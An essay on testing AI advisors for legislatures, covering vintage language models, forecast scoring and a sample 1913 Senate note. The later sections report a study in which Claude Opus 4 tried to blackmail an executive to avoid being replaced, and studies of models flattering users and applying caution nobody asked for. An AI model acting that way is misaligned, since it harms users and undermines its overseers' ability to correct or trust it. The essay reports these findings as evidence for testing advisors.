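A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931.

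They then took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each was to talkie:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes.

Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Small differences on this scale mean large differences in probability. An extra 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable.

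The rise is what we would expect if foresight fades further into the future, but surprise is not a direct measure of foresight. A description can be surprising because it contains a new name or technical word, even if talkie would have given that kind of event a high probability. The plateau is also hard to interpret, because it may show only that the vocabulary of the news had stopped becoming more unfamiliar.

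Other vintage models have earlier cut-off dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, including parliamentary debates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and lists a family called Ranke-4B with several cut-off dates. The last column of the table suggests a later choice for testing each English-language model and the latest Ranke model.

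| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | Repealing Prohibition, 1933 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | West Germany's Basic Law, 1949 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | Votes for American women, 1920 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | Limiting the House of Lords' veto, 1911 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | The Third Reform Act, 1884 |

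*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an even earlier cut-off, but none of the models discussed here could be tested on the Philadelphia convention. Little text from before 1787 exists in digital form, and TypewriterLM's training text comes mostly from the nineteenth century. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in summer 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

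### Running the test

The organisers should choose the cases by a rule, before looking at any results. They might take every new constitution and central bank that a set of countries voted on between 1931 and 1960, including those they rejected. In May 1946, for example, French voters rejected a draft constitution with a single powerful assembly, and that October they accepted one with two chambers. A test that included only the October draft would repeat the mistake of studying only the constitutions that survived. The organisers can still score forecasts of what would follow a rejection, as with Switzerland after 1959.

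Next, the testers limit the model to information available when the choice was made. A model trained only on text up to 1930 needs a briefing about 1946, but anyone who writes it today knows which facts turned out to matter. It is therefore safer to also select the documents by rule, such as by supplying the whole final debate and a week of newspapers.

The model then gives probabilities for checkable claims about specific dates, such as "this constitution will still be in force in 1966". The organisers should ask each question many times, since a model's answers to the same question can vary. For this reason, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) sampled talkie's answers repeatedly when asking it for moral judgements.

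The organisers can then measure the model against a benchmark by calculating

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / benchmark's Brier score).

Suppose talkie gives a 20 percent chance that the United States will repeal Prohibition by 1950. Its Brier score would be 0.64. In 1930 the country had never repealed any of its nineteen amendments, so a forecaster using that base rate would say zero and score 1. Talkie's skill against the base rate would be 0.36, even though it gave repeal a low probability. Senator Sheppard's hummingbird forecast would also score close to 1. To compare talkie with contemporaries like Sheppard, the organisers need a fixed list that converts the contemporaries' words into probabilities, and they should write it before they calculate any scores.

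Finally, they check whether text from after the model's cutoff date leaked into its training data. The Prohibition example would need this check, because an earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the full version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series whose library records gave only the year each one began.

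Luo and colleagues also tested several models on 1,744 historical events. By their looser standard, talkie could say something correct about 53.3 percent of the events before its cut-off and 0.9 percent of those after it. A model can't recall everything in its training text, so the share of later events that the text covers is probably higher than 0.9 percent. If talkie recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, that share is about 0.9 / 53.3, or 1.7 percent. For one version of TypewriterLM, the same calculation gives 0.6 / 20.3, or 3 percent. The true shares could be higher, since a model is less likely to recall an event from a single stray document than one that hundreds of books describe.

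Other checks look for signs of hindsight in the forecasts themselves. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) argues that a model that has never read about a date should decline to say what happened then, so a confident answer is a warning sign. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the dates in a request for an economic forecast but keeps the economic data the same. If the forecast changes, the model may be drawing on something it has read about that period.

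### How much a good score would prove

Having too few cases is a serious problem. Suppose an advisor's Brier score is better than the base rate's by 0.05 on average, and the advantage varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.3. With twelve cases, the standard error is 0.3/√12, or about 0.09, so chance could easily produce or hide the advantage. It would take 144 independent cases for the advantage to equal two standard errors. Asking ten questions about each case doesn't provide ten times the evidence, because one depression or war can decide all ten answers.

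Vintage models are also much weaker than the systems people would consult. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with talkie's design on modern web pages. It did better than talkie on standard tests, though removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription probably explains part of the difference. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30 percent as effective as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised that to 70 percent. *Chronologic* (2026), which measures how well models represent the past, finds that recent reasoning models beat talkie by a wide margin on historical knowledge, but those models also have the most hindsight.

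A good result from talkie would be encouraging, but neither a good nor a bad result would show how well a modern system would advise, because that system is a different model with different training. The most useful evidence would come from a series of vintage models of increasing size. If their forecasts for 20 or 30 years ahead improved steadily with size, that would be some reason to expect more from larger models. Levine and colleagues intend to measure this.

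The surviving text is biased too. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard's library, and it leaves out other languages and most of the English-speaking world. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in talkie. Such bias matters especially for advice on the vote, because people excluded from voting usually wrote and published less than those who excluded them. Modern influence can also return after the main training. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers while teaching it to hold a conversation, and one version of talkie ended up speaking in lists.

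Even a perfect score on state forecasts would leave the effect of each choice unknown. The organisers can at least check whether the model named the right mechanism, such as reserve banks failing to lend in a panic.

### Tests that need no outcome

Testers can find some of an advisor's faults without knowing how a choice turned out. If an advisor recommends the citizens' chamber when it is listed first among the options and opposes it when it is listed last, at least one of the answers is wrong. Consistency tests like this can only rule advisors out, because an advisor that always recommended the present system would pass them all.

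Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models almost always preferred an investment that was better in both respects, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when that option was moved within the list or when a plainly worse third option was added. These shifts changed the model's choice only when two options were nearly tied, which is likely to be common when people ask for advice about institutions.

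To try this with the chamber, someone could add the option of entrenching it at twice the cost with no extra benefit. That option is worse than ordinary entrenchment in every future, so adding it can't change the choice under expected value, maximin or minimax regret. The radical's plan to abolish the elected chamber would be a bad test because it is the best option in one future, so adding it can legitimately change the minimax-regret choice.

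The tester also has to allow for random variation. Suppose an advisor recommends the chamber in 14 of 20 separate conversations when it comes first and in 6 of 20 when it comes last. The difference is 40 percentage points with a standard error of about 14.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A single conversation in each order would have given almost no evidence that order mattered.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave language models moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice. A tester should therefore ask both "Should the country add a second chamber?" and "Should the country keep a single chamber?" and check whether the advisor contradicts itself by answering "no" to both.

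The user's opinion can also distort an AI's advice. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five leading AI assistants of the time praised an argument more if the user said they liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user challenged those answers. Newer systems may do better, but a tester can easily check by presenting the same case as a supporter, as an opponent, and without giving an opinion.

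The advice may reasonably change if the user says they care more about equality than income. But the advisor's estimate of how likely lobbyists are to capture the chamber should stay the same unless the user also supplies evidence about lobbyists. The tester should therefore compare the forecasts separately from the recommendations.

Attitudes to risk need a separate check, because an advisor can be consistent and still apply a level of caution that nobody asked for. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster studied avoided risk, but how strongly depended on which company had made them, so two legislatures with the same options could get different advice. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk. A legislature can run a simpler test by asking several companies' models about the chamber, first without instructions on risk and then with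 the decision rule it wants them to use.

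## What an AI advisor should put in its advice

After a legislature has tested an AI advisor, its members still need advice they can use. Most organisations ask less of AI. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that 60 to 69 percent of surveyed foresight practitioners used AI as a research assistant, which gathers and summarises material but can't judge it. Advice about an institution requires judgement, so the advisor has to show how it reached its view.

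To illustrate a form of advice, here is a note that an advisor might have sent the US Senate on 1 December 1913, while senators were debating the Federal Reserve bill. It uses only facts available that day, and its estimates about panics come from a count of past ones. But anyone writing such a note today knows about the Depression, so its accuracy is no evidence that somebody in 1913 could have done as well.

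### A note for the Senate, 1 December 1913

The advisor should recommend passing the bill, keeping the emergency currency law of 1908 in force until the new reserve banks open, and voting separately on letting national banks open branches.

The Senate has four options. The first is to let the 1908 law, which allows groups of banks to issue extra notes in a crisis, lapse next June and change nothing else. The second is to renew that law. No bank has used it yet, and a tax on the notes, which starts at an annual rate of 5 percent and rises to 10 percent, discourages banks from using it early. The third is to pass the bill, which creates regional reserve banks that lend to member banks. The fourth is to pass the bill and also allow banks to open branches, as Canada does. Canada's few large banks did not restrict withdrawals in 1907.

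In the fifty years since Congress created the national banks, banks across the country have restricted withdrawals three times, in 1873, 1893 and 1907. That is a rate of 0.06 a year. If the 1908 law lapses and nothing replaces it, the chance of another such panic within 15 years is 1 − e^(−0.06 × 15), or 59 percent.

Informed people hold three views of the bill. It might have no effect on panics, because most banks are small state banks that need not join (20 percent). It might halve the rate of panics (50 percent). Or it might cut the rate by nine-tenths, since Britain, where the Bank of England lends in a crisis, has had no general panic since 1866 (30 percent). The table's ranges for panics run from the least to the most hopeful view, and the best estimates are averages of the three views, weighted by these percentages.

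| Claim, if the bill passes | Range | Best estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reserve banks are open by the end of 1915 | 80–95% | 90% | National banks must join or give up their charters |
| A quarter of state banks have joined by the end of 1923 | 20–60% | 40% | Joining is voluntary, and state rules are looser |
| Wholesale prices in 1923 are at least a quarter above today's | 20–50% | 35% | Prices have risen by half since 1896, but mainly because of new gold |
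| No general restriction of withdrawals by the end of 1928 | 41–91% | 67% | The three views |
| The reserve banks keep interest rates down to help the Treasury borrow, by the end of 1933 | 50–80% | 65% | The Treasury secretary will sit on the board |
| The reserve banks still exist at the end of 1935 | 40–80% | 60% | Their charters last twenty years, and both earlier national banks lost theirs after twenty |
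| At least one general restriction by the end of 1963 | 26–95% | 66% | The three views |
| Fewer panics than if the 1908 law lapsed and nothing replaced it | 60–90% | 80% | The three views; perhaps nobody can ever check |

There is perhaps a one-in-six chance that this table omits the bill's most important effect. A great war could force countries off gold, as war forced Britain off in 1797 and the United States in 1861, and the reserve banks would then be working under rules nobody has debated.

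Senators, not the advisor, should decide three questions. The first is whether appointed officials or bankers should control credit. The second is how much risk of rising prices to accept in return for fewer panics, given that rising prices help farmers in debt and hurt savers. The third is whether the country owes protection to people whose banks choose not to join.

Congress should worry if wholesale prices rise by more than 10 percent in a year, if fewer than one state bank in ten has joined by 1916, or if a reserve bank refuses to lend to a sound member during a run. It should review these mechanisms in 1919 and hold a full review in 1931, three years before the charters expire, so that the deadline doesn't force a hasty choice.

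This advice would change if banks used the 1908 law successfully in a crisis, which would weaken the case for the bill and strengthen the case for making that law permanent. The Senate's draft also guarantees deposits. Oklahoma began a guarantee fund in 1908, and it has struggled since a large bank failed in 1909. Congress should wait to adopt a national guarantee until such state funds have paid depositors in full through a bad year.

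### The note with hindsight

Six of the seven checkable claims came true, and the best estimates have an average Brier score of 0.16. The claim about state banks failed because fewer than a tenth of them had joined by 1923. The estimate for prices had the worst score, 0.42. Prices were about 44 percent higher in 1923, largely because of the First World War.

The note mistakenly defined a panic as a general restriction on withdrawals, because that was what had happened in the three earlier panics. From late 1930 thousands of banks failed while most of the others went on paying, so this measure would have shown no panic until early 1933. The warning about refused loans was more relevant, but officials had discouraged banks from asking for loans, so there were fewer refusals to count. The note also omitted the possibility that the reserve banks would let the money supply shrink, which was arguably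 their most important effect in their first fifty years.

The 1931 review would have taken place in the middle of the collapse, shortly before the charters were originally due to expire. But Congress gave up that opportunity in 1927, when it made the charters permanent after thirteen years without a panic.

Only the first of the note's two triggers worked. When war broke out in August 1914, before the reserve banks had opened, banks issued more than $350 million under the 1908 law and did not generally restrict withdrawals. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later judged from this single use that the law was an effective remedy. Congress had extended it only to June 1915 and then let it lapse. The trigger for deposit insurance would have led Congress to keep waiting, because eight states set up guarantee funds and all of them had failed or closed by 1930. Yet the federal insurance that began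 in 1934 succeeded, perhaps because it covered the whole country rather than one state's farm economy.

### Is hedged advice useless?

The note recommends an option, and a senator can use its numbers to see what the vote depends on, even if "between 41 and 91 percent" seems no help to someone who has to vote. With no new law, the country should expect three panics in fifty years. With the bill, it should expect 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1.4, so the bill prevents about 1.6 panics on average. A senator who thinks the risks of inflation and political control are less harmful than one and a half panics has a reason to vote for the bill, and one who thinks they are worse than three panics should oppose it on any of the three views.

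The more serious complaint is that hedging favours the status quo, because people who hear that a reform is uncertain tend to wait. This is fair when advice expresses doubt only about the new option. The note also estimates the risk of keeping the existing system, which is about a 6 percent chance of another panic for each year of delay. Stating the recommendation first also helps. Some readers will still take any range as permission to do nothing, so an advisor should say plainly when waiting looks like the worse choice.

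### When many governments ask the same advisor

Suppose ten governments each ask whether to adopt a reform, and any advisor has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten get bad advice is about one in ten million if they use ten independent advisors, but 20 percent if they share one. The average number of badly advised governments is two in both cases, but sharing an advisor makes the errors coincide, as Kemmerer's did in the Andes. It also leaves no country that chose differently, so nobody can discover the mistake by comparison.

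Using different companies' models only partly solves this. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Errors about institutions might coincide more or less often than errors on these test questions, which had known answers.

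MacAskill and Davidson (2026) forecast in *The importance of AI character* that there will be only a handful of leading AI companies, whose approaches may be correlated because they copy what seems to work. Goldhaber sees an advantage in shared advisors. He argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that if these advisors used reliable methods for finding the truth, they would probably identify the same great dangers and help humanity coordinate a response.

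Goldhaber is right that governments can cooperate more easily if they accept the same facts. But his argument depends on the methods being reliable, and nobody has shown that they are for effects over generations. An advisor should therefore disclose which model wrote the advice and, if its developer knows, roughly how many other governments have asked a similar question. A government should also consult people who start from a different theory.

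### Flattery, persuasion and self-interest

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more. A minister's satisfaction with an AI advisor is therefore poor evidence of its quality. MacAskill and Davidson think that competition for users may push companies towards flattering models. One precaution is to have an official ask the question without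 knowing which answer the minister wants.

AI can also change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points.

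Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.01 percent of the American ones asked whom or what to vote for. But 5.75 percent touched on politics, policy or social issues, and a model could influence opinions in any of them. A legislature may find a long, well-informed brief the most persuasive kind of advice and the hardest to check. It could ask the advisor to name the few claims that would reverse the recommendation if they were false, and have its own staff check those.

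The developer's interests matter most when the advice is about AI itself. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour more regulation. If a legislature asks an OpenAI or Anthropic model about AI rules, the model's developer or its president has taken a side in that debate.

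The model might have a stake in the policies it advises on. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. When Claude Opus 4 learned that a system with different goals was about to replace it, it tried to blackmail the executive responsible in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment is evidence that a model can act to avoid replacement, but much weaker evidence that models slant their policy advice. A tester could check for slant by comparing a model's advice on AI rules with its advice on similar rules for aviation or medicines.

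### What the developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic intends its model Claude to behave. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer opinions. It also says Claude should be truthful and calibrated about uncertainty (Mowshowitz lists both standards in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). It treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy, as a failure of honesty, so an advisor that said only "experts disagree" for that reason would break the rule.

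Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine the structures through which people debate, decide and govern themselves. It can help people improve those structures, so it does not have to defend the status quo. The constitution also says that Anthropic's own interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The guidance now rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, encouraged thoughtful answers to contested questions without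 promoting any particular agenda. The September 2025 edition also ruled out using models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one overall.

One of the new defaults asks models to follow relevant social norms. This is sensible for a model's own conduct, but a legislature considering whether to change a norm needs advice that doesn't assume the norm is right. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases, and choosing a constitution is among the hardest. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to its own constitution. Both documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but finding out how their models behave requires testing.

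### Can AI shorten reflection?

A better AI might seem able to answer the three questions that the 1913 note left to the senators. In 2018 the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that humanity might spend 10,000 years debating its values before settling its long-term future, a period he called the long reflection. He has since proposed a broader aim, "viatopia", a state of society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* says in a footnote that superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that reflection might not take long in calendar time.

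Stefan Torges disagreed in November 2026 in *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. He distinguishes learning, which is reaching more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter, from becoming, which is changing what one values. AI can speed up learning enormously, but Torges thinks becoming happens only through experience, practice and choice, at the pace of a human life.

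Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and tells him that with more reflection he would give up his wish for revenge. This gives him something to consider, but he still wants revenge, and on Torges's view only doing the reflection himself would change that. Different ways of simulating his reflection might also give different answers, and he would have to choose which to trust. Predicting his choice doesn't help either. If the prediction is still true after he hears it, either he would have made that choice anyway or hearing the prediction caused him to make it.

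Letting the AI decide for him would bring him back to the question he started with, because he would have to choose between an AI that follows his present values and one that follows the values he would eventually reach. Torges adds that even if moral facts exist and AI discovers them, people would still have to care enough to act on them.

The two positions are closer than they look. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* says that reflection might take thousands of years if people want to do all of it themselves and won't defer to AI advisors, or might take only months. Torges accepts that months would be possible with almost complete deference. But he doubts that deference is harmless, because we would have to live, with our current values, in a world suited to people who had reflected for thousands of years longer than we have. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* doesn't fix the length of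 reflection in advance. A leading country might pause AI development for a month, use the time to think, and then decide with better information whether to extend the pause.

Torges argues from examples and has no measurements of how fast values change. History suggests that values can change fairly quickly on a single question. Support for women's suffrage among Swiss men who voted rose by 33 points between the referendums of 1959 and 1971. Deaths and new voters replaced perhaps a quarter of the electorate in that time, which could explain at most 25 of those points, so many men probably changed their minds. AI might speed up such changes by acting as a teacher or coach, roles that Torges accepts. But the experiments on persuasion suggest that it would be hard to tell whether people had changed their values on their own or because a model persuaded them.

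His distinction is useful even if becoming is faster than he thinks. An AI could have told the Senate within minutes how often guarantee funds had failed, but it could not have settled how much inflation the senators would accept to have one fewer panic. If it had put its own answer in the note, it would have hidden a value judgement among the forecasts.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). If a government asks an AI system how to respond, the system should first name the options, which could include a permanent treaty with inspectors, a provisional agreement that expires after three years unless countries renew it, and continued reliance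 on national rules.

The advisor can attach probabilities to claims with dates, such as that at least a hundred countries will endorse a text by 23 November 2027, or that inspectors will have visited a leading developer by 2030. A forecast about whether the framework will prevent a disaster may never be checkable. Governments should decide how much risk to accept for faster medical progress and how much say countries without AI companies should have.

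The leading AI models belong to companies that the framework might regulate. The 193 UN members may also consult the same few models, so similar proposals from most delegations could reflect a shared source more than independent agreement. Delegations should say which models they used and have people with no financial ties to AI developers check the main forecasts.

A year is long enough to collect a lot of evidence, but probably too short for countries to resolve their disagreements about values. That favours a provisional agreement, much like the one-year constitution that *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* imagines countries adopting before they renegotiate. The same essay warns that people who hold power for a short time can use it to secure longer and longer terms, so the overseers should have no vote on renewal. An advisor that favours this option should also say what would change its mind.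 For instance, if the countries with the most advanced AI refused to admit inspectors, the agreement might give false reassurance, and national rules could be the better choice.
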